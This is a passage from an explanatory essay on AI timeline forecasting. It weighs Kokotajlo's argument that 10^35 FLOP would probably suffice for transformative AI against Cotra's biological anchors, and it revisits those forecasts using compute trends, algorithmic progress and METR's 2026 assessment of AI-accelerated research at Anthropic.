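which is almost exactly +6. This also shows roughly how much probability Cotra's 2020 distribution has below 10^29 FLOP. Her model gives about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, so it must give about 8% to requirements that the runs of 2030 could meet. The same calculation for 2036, when she had about 15%, gives 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP.

The researcher Abram Demski asked how Kokotajlo's conclusion could hold if the rapid growth in training compute turned out to be temporary. He pointed out that +12 would be about 75 years away at the older rate of one order of magnitude every six or seven years, and about twelve years away at the faster rate. Kokotajlo answered that the growth rate determines how quickly the world moves through the distribution, but not the distribution's shape. He expected something like the historical rate plus a large one-time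 increase in spending.

### Moving 30 points of probability

In his post, Kokotajlo calculates how much a different answer to Question Two would change the date. He starts with Cotra's distribution, which has 50% of its probability below 10^35 FLOP, and raises that share to 80%. He takes the extra 30 percentage points from the amounts above 10^35 and spreads them over the amounts below it in proportion to the probability already there.

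When Cotra's running total reaches 30%, it has covered 60% of the probability below her median (30/50). Adding 60% of the 30 points, or 18, raises the total there from 30% to 48%. In her forecast this point falls shortly after 2040, so the median moves from about 2050 to about 2040.

Multiplying every running total below 10^35 by 80/50, or 1.6, gives the same result. This is renormalising, which means ruling out some hypotheses and raising all the others by the same factor so that they again sum to 100%. Here the amounts below 10^35 sum to 80% because Kokotajlo rules out only part of the probability above it. The table applies the method to other answers, using a straight line between Cotra's 15% by 2036 and her 47% by 2050.

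| Answer to Question Two | Factor | Median year | Chance of TAI before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Cotra) | 1 | 2052 | 8% |
| 65% | 1.3 | 2046 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2043 | 13% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2042 | 14% |

Going from 80% to 90% hardly matters here, although it halves the chance of failure. The last column is more of a problem for Kokotajlo, who gave about a 50% chance for 2030 in his exchange with Carlsmith. Renormalising Cotra's distribution gives a much lower figure, so most of Kokotajlo's near-term probability must have another source.

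Kokotajlo called his calculation conservative, partly because his own answer was 90%. He also pointed out that the method produces an "obviously silly" cliff at 10^35 FLOP. Amounts just below 10^35 become 1.6 times as probable as before, while amounts just above it keep only 40% of their probability, so the curve drops by a factor of four at that point. He thought a sensible curve would start falling before 10^35, with the probability removed there moved to lower amounts.

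### A bridge and a trillion dollars

Kokotajlo illustrated the method with a bridge. Suppose somebody is building one near his home town, and you wonder how much steel it will take. You know little about bridges, so your guesses range from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You drop the guesses above that and spread their probability over the amounts that remain, so a few hundred tons becomes more likely, as well as a few hundred thousand.

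If each of the seven factors of ten started with the same probability, the probability of 100 to 1,000 tons was one in seven, or 14%. About 3.65 factors of ten remain, so that probability rises to 27%.

Shimi offered a different analogy, in which someone explains how to make a product with 10^12 dollars. Shimi saw no reason for this to raise anyone's hopes of making it with 10^6 dollars. If the plan works with 10^6 dollars, its author should have described it that way, and if it doesn't, it is no evidence about whether the product can be made for that amount.

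Kokotajlo accepted part of this. He admitted that his choice of +12 looked suspicious, and said his figures for Crystal Nights probably show that it would fail with a million times less compute. But he thought his scenarios were little evidence either way about +6, and mainly showed that the requirement was unlikely to exceed +12.

Shimi then agreed that learning an upper limit should raise the probability of smaller amounts, but he still thought it mattered where the probability came from. Someone might doubt that the first general AI will come from scaling up existing methods. Kokotajlo's scenarios could convince them that scaling takes less compute than they thought, without convincing them that it will produce general AI before another method does. A plan that needed an affordable amount of compute would do more to change their mind about which method will come first.

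### When renormalising goes wrong

Collman raised a more general objection with a game. Someone tosses two fair coins. You score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a 3. Renormalising the remaining probabilities gives 67% for a 1 and 33% for a 2. The correct answer is 50% each, because the second coin is independent of the first, so all the probability of a 3 should go to a 2.

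He applied this to AI with invented figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that approach X is viable, in which case TAI needs at most +5. If X isn't viable, there is almost no chance that +5 is enough. You also give 30% to requirements of +13 or more. Now you learn that another approach, Y, is 95% likely to be viable and would need at most +12. Most of the 30% has to move to requirements of +12 or less, but you have learned nothing about X, so the probability that +5 is enough should stay at almost exactly 20%. Renormalising would raise it to about 26%.

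Kokotajlo replied that renormalising does work in the coin game if you list the outcomes in enough detail. There are four equally likely pairs of coins, and seeing heads on the second coin rules out two of them. One is the pair that scores 3, and the other is one of the two pairs that score 1. The two remaining pairs then have a probability of 50% each.

The disagreement is thus about what else the evidence removes. Bayes' rule for each possible requirement k is

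P(k after the evidence) = P(k before) × P(evidence if k is true) / P(evidence)

Renormalising is correct when the evidence was equally likely under every remaining hypothesis. The bridge example meets this condition because the world record would be the same whether the local bridge took 300 tons or 30,000. The coin example doesn't, because a score of 2 guarantees that the second coin landed heads, while a score of 1 leaves a 50% chance that it did.

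Kokotajlo tried to restate Collman's view as three cases. If new ideas arrive soon, +6 is enough. If they don't but current methods scale, the requirement is between +7 and +12. If neither happens, it is above +12. As an illustration, suppose new ideas have a 20% chance of arriving soon and current methods have an independent 60% chance of scaling.

| Requirement | Before | After learning that current methods scale | After renormalising |
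|---|---|---|---|
| +6 or less | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| +7 to +12 | 48% | 80% | 71% |
| More than +12 | 32% | 0% | 0% |

New ideas don't quite fit as an example, because the compute requirement assumes the ideas of 2020. Collman was thinking more of existing techniques amplifying one another unexpectedly. He guessed that about 80% of his probability for very small requirements came from such effects and 20% from straightforward scaling. If the scenarios raise only the scaling part, by Kokotajlo's factor of 1.6, the total rises by a factor of 0.8 + (0.2 × 1.6), or 1.12. A 10% chance would become about 11%, not the 16% you would get by applying the factor to the whole.

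### What the scenarios are evidence of

Kokotajlo replied that he didn't see why his post should count against the lower part of the range, which it hardly discussed. He also thought the case for +12 was almost as strong for +11, and only slightly weaker again for +10. A reader who accepts this has a reason to put less probability on amounts just under 10^35 too, which leaves more for the small amounts.

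This second answer has a large effect. A straight line between Cotra's 15% at about 10^31 FLOP and her 50% at 10^35 gives about 32% at 10^33. If the scenarios convince a reader that 10^35 has an 80% chance of being enough and 10^33 a 75% chance, renormalising below 10^33 multiplies Cotra's figures by about 2.3 instead of 1.6. Her 8% at 10^29 FLOP then becomes 18% instead of 13%.

Collman fully agreed that this would follow for readers who accept the argument at lower amounts. He still expected many of them to raise their probabilities for +5 to +8 by a larger factor than those for +1 to +4. He thought the scenarios show that +12 is probably enough even if nothing scales surprisingly well, while the smallest amounts would be enough only if something did scale that well.

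The two ended closer than they began. Collman expected the probability of small requirements to rise somewhat, but by less than full renormalising would imply, and he wasn't at all sure how much. Kokotajlo conceded that readers are not completely ignorant about how the evidence bears on each hypothesis, but he still thought most of them should shift their probabilities at least as much as renormalising implies.

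Collman is right about the general rule, but here the answer depends on which scenario persuaded the reader. OmegaStar and GPT-7 learn mostly from quick feedback, so a reader who expects them to be transformative is rejecting the main reason behind Cotra's medium and long horizons. That reader should move probability to her short-horizon anchor, whose median is only 10^31 FLOP, and renormalising doesn't move enough of it there. Crystal Nights barely fits into 10^35 FLOP even with its shortcuts, so a reader who relies on it should instead expect a requirement near the top of the range.

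### The smoothness argument

Kokotajlo also had an argument that doesn't depend on renormalising. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that +12 is enough but less than 20% that +6 is. More than 60 percentage points must then lie between +7 and +12. He considered this overconfident, because nobody knows enough about AI to pick out such a narrow range.

Kokotajlo drew the distribution he thought such a person would need, trying to be as charitable as possible to long timelines. It gives a 1% chance that one more order of magnitude of compute is required, 2% that two are, 3% that three are, and so on up to twelve. That adds up to 21% by +6 and 78% by +12, close to the figures he wanted. Only 22 percentage points remain for everything above +12, and the curve would need 66 to fall as gently as it rose, so it has to drop steeply just after +12. Kokotajlo asked why anyone should be so much more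 confident in +11 than in +13.

Shimi thought there was a good reason. If researchers failed with a trillion times more compute, building TAI this way would have to be fundamentally difficult, and another factor of ten would be unlikely to help. He admitted that this reasoning felt a bit weird to him. It also undermines the peak, because if +11 had failed, +12 would also be unlikely to succeed. A reader who reasons this way and still reaches 80% by +12 must therefore put most of that 80% much lower down.

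However, the distribution doesn't have to peak at +12. A bell curve centred on +9, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 orders of magnitude, has 20% below +6 and 80% below +12 without changing abruptly. The table shows bell curves for four different probabilities below +6, each with 80% below +12.

| Chance that +6 is enough | Centre of the curve | Middle 80% of the probability | Chance that 10^23 FLOP was already enough |
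|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +9.6 | +6.0 to +13.2 | 0.03% |
| 20% | +9.0 | +4.4 to +13.6 | 0.6% |
| 25% | +8.7 | +3.6 to +13.7 | 1.4% |
| 40% | +7.4 | +0.4 to +14.4 | 9% |

So smoothness alone doesn't rule out 20%, or even 10%. The remaining objection is overconfidence, and it is fairly strong against 10%. That curve implies that we know the requirement to within about seven orders of magnitude, even though the medians of Cotra's anchors are up to thirteen apart. A bell curve with 40% by +6 has the opposite problem, because it gives a 9% chance that AlphaStar's training compute would have been enough.

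Kokotajlo suggested that someone with 80% by +12 should have at least 50% by +9 and "at least, idk, 25%" by +6. These minimums are only slightly higher than the 45% by +9 and 21% by +6 in the distribution he had called silly. They also put ten points on each order of magnitude from +10 to +12, leaving 20 for everything above. His own view was much further from the steep curve. He thought the range up to +6 should have about as much probability as the range from +7 to +12, which would mean 40% for each if the total is 80%.

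### Carlsmith's 25% by 10^29 FLOP

Carlsmith had the same argument with Kokotajlo in the discussion below *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which collects critics' responses to Carlsmith's report. He understood Kokotajlo to claim that 80% by +12 requires 40% by +6. That would be true of a log-uniform distribution, in which every factor of ten has the same probability, here 80/12 or 6.7 points. Carlsmith denied that avoiding a spike near +12 commits anyone to something so specific.

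Kokotajlo answered with a drawing like the one above. Then he noticed that Carlsmith gave a 25% chance that 10^29 FLOP or less would be enough for APS-AI, and a 20% chance of APS-AI by 2030. He decided they had relatively little to argue about, since for practical purposes 20% was not much different from his own 50%. Carlsmith thought the difference could well matter for decisions, especially if AI is much more dangerous when it arrives early.

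They did agree about the shape of the curve. Carlsmith accepted something close to Kokotajlo's claim for people who put 80% by +12, and Kokotajlo accepted that someone with only 55% by +12 can put relatively little by +6. Carlsmith's 65% by +12 gives him some of that latitude. He puts 25% by +6 (4.2 points per order of magnitude), 40% between +6 and +12 (6.7 points per order of magnitude), and 35% above +12. Kokotajlo tried to draw a curve through these figures by changing Cotra's as little as possible, and managed to keep it fairly smooth, with 10% left for the possibility that even +50 would not be enough.

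Kokotajlo later estimated a date from Carlsmith's figures. He guessed that Carlsmith's running total would reach 50% at about +10, which agrees with a straight line between the two known points. When he entered this into an online version of Davidson's model, it gave a 50% chance of a "singularity" by 2033. Cotra's model would give a much later date for the same requirement, partly because Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains.

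This feedback could make the distance between +6 and +12 matter less. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company, if the company goes as fast as it can. If a system at +6 could do all of that research, effective compute might reach +12 about a year later. The guess is very uncertain, and it is relevant here only if full automation arrives well before +12.

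### The credences and Cotra's anchors

The table compares the three views with the medians of Cotra's anchors. Values with an asterisk are interpolated along straight lines, starting from 0% at 10^23 FLOP. Those with a dagger come from Cotra's dates, as calculated above. Carlsmith's figures are for APS-AI, and Kokotajlo's are his suggested minimum, not his own estimate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Anchor with its median here | Cotra, 2020 | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo's minimum |
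|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | Lifetime | 7%* | 21%* | 21%* |
| 10^29 | | 8%† | 25% | 25% |
| 10^31 | Short horizon | 15%† | 38%* | 42%* |
| 10^32 | | 24%* | 45%* | 50% |
| 3 × 10^33 | Genome | 37%* | 55%* | 65%* |
| 3 × 10^34 | Medium horizon | 46%* | 62%* | 75%* |
| 10^35 | | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Carlsmith's probability is 1.3 times Cotra's at 10^35 FLOP, but about three times hers at 10^29. Scaling up her distribution to match his 65% at 10^35 would give only about 10% at 10^29. To reach his 25% there, a forecaster has to disagree with her about the anchors.

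Only the lifetime anchor has its median below 10^29 FLOP, and Cotra gives it a weight of just 5%. The other source of probability is the short-horizon anchor, with a weight of 20%. Epoch AI describes its horizon lengths as log-uniform between 1 and 1,000 subjective seconds, so a third of its probability is already on horizons under ten seconds. If all of it were on the one-second horizon of a language model, its median would fall by a factor of about 30, to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Suppose the model also needs only as much processing power as the brain, about 10^15 FLOP per second, rather than ten times as much, as in Cotra's central estimate. It would then also have a tenth of the parameters, and the two changes together would lower the median by a further factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63, to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

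Most of the short-horizon anchor's 20% would then lie below 10^29, along with most of the lifetime anchor's 5%. The other anchors add a little, which brings the total close to 25%. Neither change is extreme, and Cotra later saw short-horizon training as the default. A reader who prefers the medians in Epoch AI's guide would need larger changes to reach the same total, because its median for the short-horizon anchor is about 10^32 FLOP, ten times higher than in Cotra's report.

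### The five designs with a million times less compute

In 2023, Kokotajlo wrote that he still wanted the debate his post was meant to start. He suggested comparing OmegaStar with a version that has only six extra orders of magnitude of compute, and asking whether the smaller version would be much less likely to work or whether people would give basically the same reasons for and against it.

The budgets make it possible to say what each design would lose.

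| Design | With 10^35 FLOP | With 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | 10^15 parameters and 30,000 games | 3 × 10^9 parameters and 30,000 games, or 10^12 parameters and 100 games |
| GPT-7, trained only on existing human text | Reducible loss 8 times lower than GPT-3's | Reducible loss 7 times lower than GPT-3's |
| Crystal Nights | Must be 3 million times as efficient as evolution | Must be 3 trillion times as efficient |
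| Skunkworks | A million variants, each simulated with a million times more compute | Either the variants or the extra compute for each |
| Neuromorph | 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains | 100 generations of 100 brains |

Crystal Nights and Neuromorph have almost no chance of working at this level of compute. Even with generous assumptions, the shortcuts can't make up a factor of three trillion, and trial and error over a hundred generations of brains would find very little.

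Several of the doubts about OmegaStar have nothing to do with compute, such as who writes the reward for each game and whether skill at games carries over to ordinary work. But compute also limits its size. If it plays the whole library for as long as AlphaStar played StarCraft, it can have only about 33 times as many parameters as AlphaStar, which is the size of three honeybee brains by Kokotajlo's comparison with synapses. The version with 10^12 parameters seems more promising, though a hundred games may be too few to teach general skills.

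Of the systems in these scenarios, the language model loses the least from a smaller budget. With about 3 × 10^14 tokens of human text, 10^29 FLOP is enough to train a model with 5.6 × 10^13 parameters. By Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, its reducible loss is 0.045, compared with 0.037 for GPT-7 on the same text. Once the text runs out, a million times more compute barely lowers the loss. The larger budget would still have room for checked answers that the model writes itself and for a long search over bureaucracies. The smaller budget doesn't leave enough compute for these after training.

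This answers a good part of Shimi's objection. The scenarios as Kokotajlo wrote them do need most of 10^35 FLOP, but the design with the best evidence doesn't get much worse at predicting text at 10^29. How quickly a reader's probability should fall between 10^35 and 10^29 therefore depends on how much of it came from language models. Of Carlsmith's 65 percentage points, 35 came from networks like GPT-7 and 26 from OmegaStar. If, as a guess, half of the 35 and a quarter of the 26 survived the reduction in compute, he would be left with 24%, close to the 25% he gave.

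## Where AI systems since 2020 fall between 10^23 and 10^35 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model it released in July 2025. That is around 1,700 times GPT-3's training compute, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that the training compute of the largest models grew about fourfold a year. Grok 4 fits that trend, since GPT-4 used around 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, and 28 months of growth at that rate would bring the figure to about 5 × 10^26.

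Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 69 were language models, and nobody had trained a game-playing model of that size since 2017. So developers have stayed much closer to Amp(GPT-7) than to OmegaStar.

### Counting better algorithms

A developer in 2025 also gets more out of each FLOP than OpenAI did in 2020, so Grok 4's effective compute, measured from 2020, is higher than its training compute. Most estimates of algorithmic progress fall between three and six times a year. Over five years, that multiplies Grok 4's compute by between 243 and 7,776, or 2.4 to 3.9 orders of magnitude.

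| | Progress of 3x a year | Progress of 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's effective compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^30 |
| Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Largest run of late 2026, extrapolated (FLOP) | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^32 |

Kokotajlo counts from 10^23 FLOP, slightly below GPT-3, so on his scale Grok 4 is between +6.1 and +7.6. The last row assumes that training compute has kept growing 3.6-fold a year since Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten reports this rate from John Crox's 2025 comparison of earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Effective compute therefore reached her 2030 forecast of about 9 × 10^28 FLOP around 2025.

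Most of Cotra's error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model she said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had used in 2012, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since nobody could optimise for one directly. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements.

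She also capped the total gain this century at two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon anchor and three for the medium-horizon one. At threefold a year, a gain of two orders of magnitude takes just over four years. If the usual estimates are right, researchers passed her short-horizon cap in 2024.

### Disputes about algorithmic progress

Those estimates are much less certain than the compute figures. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. Over five years, that interval implies a reduction of 1.3 to 3.6 orders of magnitude in the compute needed. At the low end, Grok 4's effective compute would be only about 10^28 FLOP.

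In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT investigated the sources of the 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency that earlier work implied had occurred between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested by removing them from small models accounted for less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Much of the remainder came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

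GPT-3 was already a transformer, so an average over 2012 to 2023 may overstate what researchers have added since 2020. But Shah expects the published estimates to be too low, because they leave out proprietary models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well.

David Schneider-Joseph questions the starting point. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* highlights, he notes that Cotra compared human designs with natural ones using examples such as dialysis machines and solar panels, which have little to do with the algorithms of 2020. Repeating the comparison in 2025 might give the same requirement for the algorithms of 2025, and then none of the progress since 2020 would count towards meeting it. The objection is strong against Cotra's neural network anchors but weaker against Kokotajlo's scenarios, most obviously Amp(GPT-7), which starts from a particular model of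 2020.

Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, now calls the idea that training compute as a single number determines capability "increasingly fraught". How much compute an algorithm saves depends on the test chosen to judge when the old and new models are equally capable. The group now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter *AI #197* (December 2026) that OpenAI has suggested another measure by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a scaling law could convert it into effective compute. But base-model perplexity would not reflect what a model later learns from reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning.

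### AI research at Anthropic

Cotra's revised standard for transformative AI, automating most of machine learning research, is easier to check than economic growth. The best outside evidence on it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks on the investigation. The team studied the scores of released and unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

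The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so help from AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

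Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. This figure is hard to compare with the 1.7-fold speedup because research also needs computers for experiments. If, for illustration, progress grows with the square root of labour when the supply of computers is fixed, a 1.7-fold speedup requires 2.9 times as much effective labour, and 12 times as much would speed up progress 3.5-fold. The employees were probably overestimating,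 unless computers limit research even more than this.

People still direct the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. He added that METR thought the pace of AI development could increase further by default. So the strongest systems fall short even of Cotra's lower bar, but they have started to affect how fast their successors improve.

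### Long tasks, mathematics and the economy

Progress looks slower in data on everyday use. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's task lengths with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. METR's tests are limited to tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which makes them tidier than real work. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the task length at which its systems succeed 80% of the time was much shorter than the forecasts implied, and it grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026.

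Naam's evidence and METR's finding at Anthropic can both be right. A researcher who gives AI systems many short tasks and checks the results may work much faster, even if no system can finish a month-long project. But a transformative system in Cotra's original sense would have to finish such projects with little supervision. A smarter model also isn't always more useful. Zvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, had become smarter but worse at many practical things.

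AI systems have advanced furthest in mathematics. Zvi's *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the result stands, it is strong evidence against the view that larger language models would never reason well. It is weaker evidence that AI could run a company or a laboratory, where no program can check each step.

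AI's economic effect is still far below the tenfold faster growth that Cotra's definition requires. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. But the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so even a company with revenue of $100 billion would account for less than 0.1% of it.

### Updating on the lack of transformative AI at +6

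Suppose that 10^29 effective FLOP was not enough. A forecaster should then drop the probability on requirements up to +6 and renormalise the rest. If F(x) is the probability that +x is enough, the new answer to Question Two is

P(at most +12, given more than +6) = (F(12) − F(6)) / (1 − F(6))

Kokotajlo suggested a minimum of 25% by +6 and 80% by +12, which gives 55/75, or 73%. Carlsmith's 25% and 65% give 40/75, or 53%. The same formula works for +9, which the largest runs have already passed if algorithms improve sixfold a year. Carlsmith's and Cotra's probabilities by +9 are interpolated.

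| | Original answer | If +6 was not enough | If +9 was not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's minimum | 80% | 73% | 60% |
| Carlsmith (for APS-AI) | 65% | 53% | 36% |
| Cotra, 2020 | 50% | 46% | 34% |

Ruling out requirements up to +6 hardly changes Cotra's answer, because she gave them only 8%. It lowers Kokotajlo's from 80% to 67%, because he put 40% on requirements up to +6 and another 40% between +6 and +12.

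The premise is doubtful because a sufficient model could exist before anyone sees its effects. Cotra defines TAI by the growth it would cause if people used it wherever that was profitable, so ordinary growth statistics can't rule one out. Companies also use their best models internally first. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Since Anthropic's staff still make the most important contributions themselves, an unreleased model that could replace them seems unlikely, but the public record is several months behind.

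A more serious problem is that researchers have had little time to learn what 10^29 effective FLOP can do. Davidson allowed experts two to five years to experiment with a new quantity of compute. On the figures above, developers reached this level between mid-2024 and mid-2025, which gave them about 1.5 to 2.5 years with it by late 2026.

We can allow for this with one more number. Let q be the probability that we would already have noticed TAI if +6 were enough. The formula becomes

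(F(12) − q × F(6)) / (1 − q × F(6))

With q at 50%, Kokotajlo's minimum shape gives 77% and Carlsmith's figures give 60%.

Both formulas account only for the absence of TAI. Forecasters have also seen AI systems speed up research and prove difficult theorems, and these achievements are more likely if the requirement is close than if it is above +12. If they are three times as likely when the requirement is between +6 and +12 as when it is above +12, Carlsmith's remaining odds of 40 to 35 become 120 to 35, and his answer rises from 53% to 77%. The factor of three is a guess, but any factor above about 1.6 returns his answer to at least 65%. On balance, the evidence since 2020 doesn't seem to count against a high answer to Question Two.

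### From compute to dates

Carlsmith estimated about a 20% chance of APS-AI by 2030, and Kokotajlo read his figures as implying a 50% chance of a singularity by 2033. Carlsmith had allowed for only one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement by 2030, and doubted whether anyone would spend $50 billion on a training run by then. With faster progress, the same beliefs about how much training compute is needed lead to earlier dates. The table extends both growth rates and assumes that 10^29 FLOP was not enough.

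| Effective compute (FLOP) | Kokotajlo's minimum | Carlsmith | Year at 3x a year | Year at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 33% | 27% | 2028 | 2026 |
| 10^33 | 47% | 36% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10^35 | 73% | 53% | 2031 | 2028 |

On the slower path, effective compute reaches 10^34 FLOP in spring 2030. Carlsmith's distribution gives 44% at that level, more than twice his original 20%, although he would still lower the figure to account for delays.

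These dates depend on compute continuing to grow. In 2024, Epoch AI studied the limits to that growth and estimated how large a training run would be feasible in 2030.

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity from sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Supply of chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
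| Delays between steps that must happen in order | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that electricity would be the first limit. Its estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but more efficient chips, simpler number formats and longer training would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. It would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

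If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 59,000 over ten years. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then equal 1.2 × 10^34 effective FLOP, about an eighth of Kokotajlo's 10^35. At sixfold a year, it would equal 1.2 × 10^37, far above his figure. Reaching 10^35 in ten years would take improvement of about 3.7-fold a year. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI did not predict whether anybody would pay for it.

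### Biological anchors in hindsight

If 10^35 effective FLOP comes within reach around 2030, Cotra's median of about 2050 was too late even if she was right about the compute required. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's extension of her model, the model gave AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's framework was largely sound but that one badly estimated input made its date wrong. It credits Marius Hobbhahn with noticing that she had made the model overconfident by using fixed values for halving times instead of distributions.

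Kokotajlo argued that the requirement was lower than Cotra thought, but her largest known error concerns how fast effective compute grows toward it, so this verdict doesn't quite vindicate him either. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, it gains an extra three orders of magnitude in a little over six years. That would have brought her dates forward a good deal with no change to her 50% at 10^35 FLOP. Nobody has yet tested his answer to Question Two.

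Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, is much harsher. He believes that Open Philanthropy reached its long timelines by invalid reasoning, promoted them at the expense of better views and let them guide its funding. He asked people with inside knowledge to correct him. One commenter agreed that a median of about thirty years fairly summarised the organisation's view in 2020, but thought this view had made little difference to technical grants, because funders prefer to prepare for short timelines, where they can have more influence.

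The same respondent called forecasting from compute the worst method "except all those other approaches that have been tried". They thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out the acceleration AI would cause before TAI. METR's findings don't support this for the years up to 2025, since the speedup at Anthropic began only around October of that year. Faster algorithmic progress better explains the earlier error, though acceleration from AI may matter a great deal from now on.

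Another participant doubted that an admittedly crazy argument should move anyone far, even if no better one is available. They reasoned that there will be crazy arguments for every possible date, so hearing one for 2050 is hardly evidence for that date. The defender answered that the framework has a fair chance of being broadly right, and listed what would make it more convincing. For example, researchers could compare natural and human designs in more cases and check whether the gap was similar in 1950 and 2000. This would also test Schneider-Joseph's objection.

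Kokotajlo said in the discussion that he had changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the method gives 2030 as easily as 2050, the intuition must come first. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. A median of 2030 looks much better than 2050 now, but a forecaster can reach it by assuming either a low compute requirement or fast growth, and the date alone doesn't show which assumption was correct.

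### What Kokotajlo's forecasts rest on now

Kokotajlo and his colleagues still use effective compute in their model, but they now infer the requirement from what AI systems already do at leading companies instead of imagining what a huge training run could build. Their first target is an automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028.

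By August they were using METR's task lengths, company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes programmers) as evidence, and they preferred uplift. In a simplified version of the model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and expected an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

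METR's investigation then sharply changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that a 1.7-fold speedup by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They all give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would come close to the virtual remote worker in Cotra's 2020 report.

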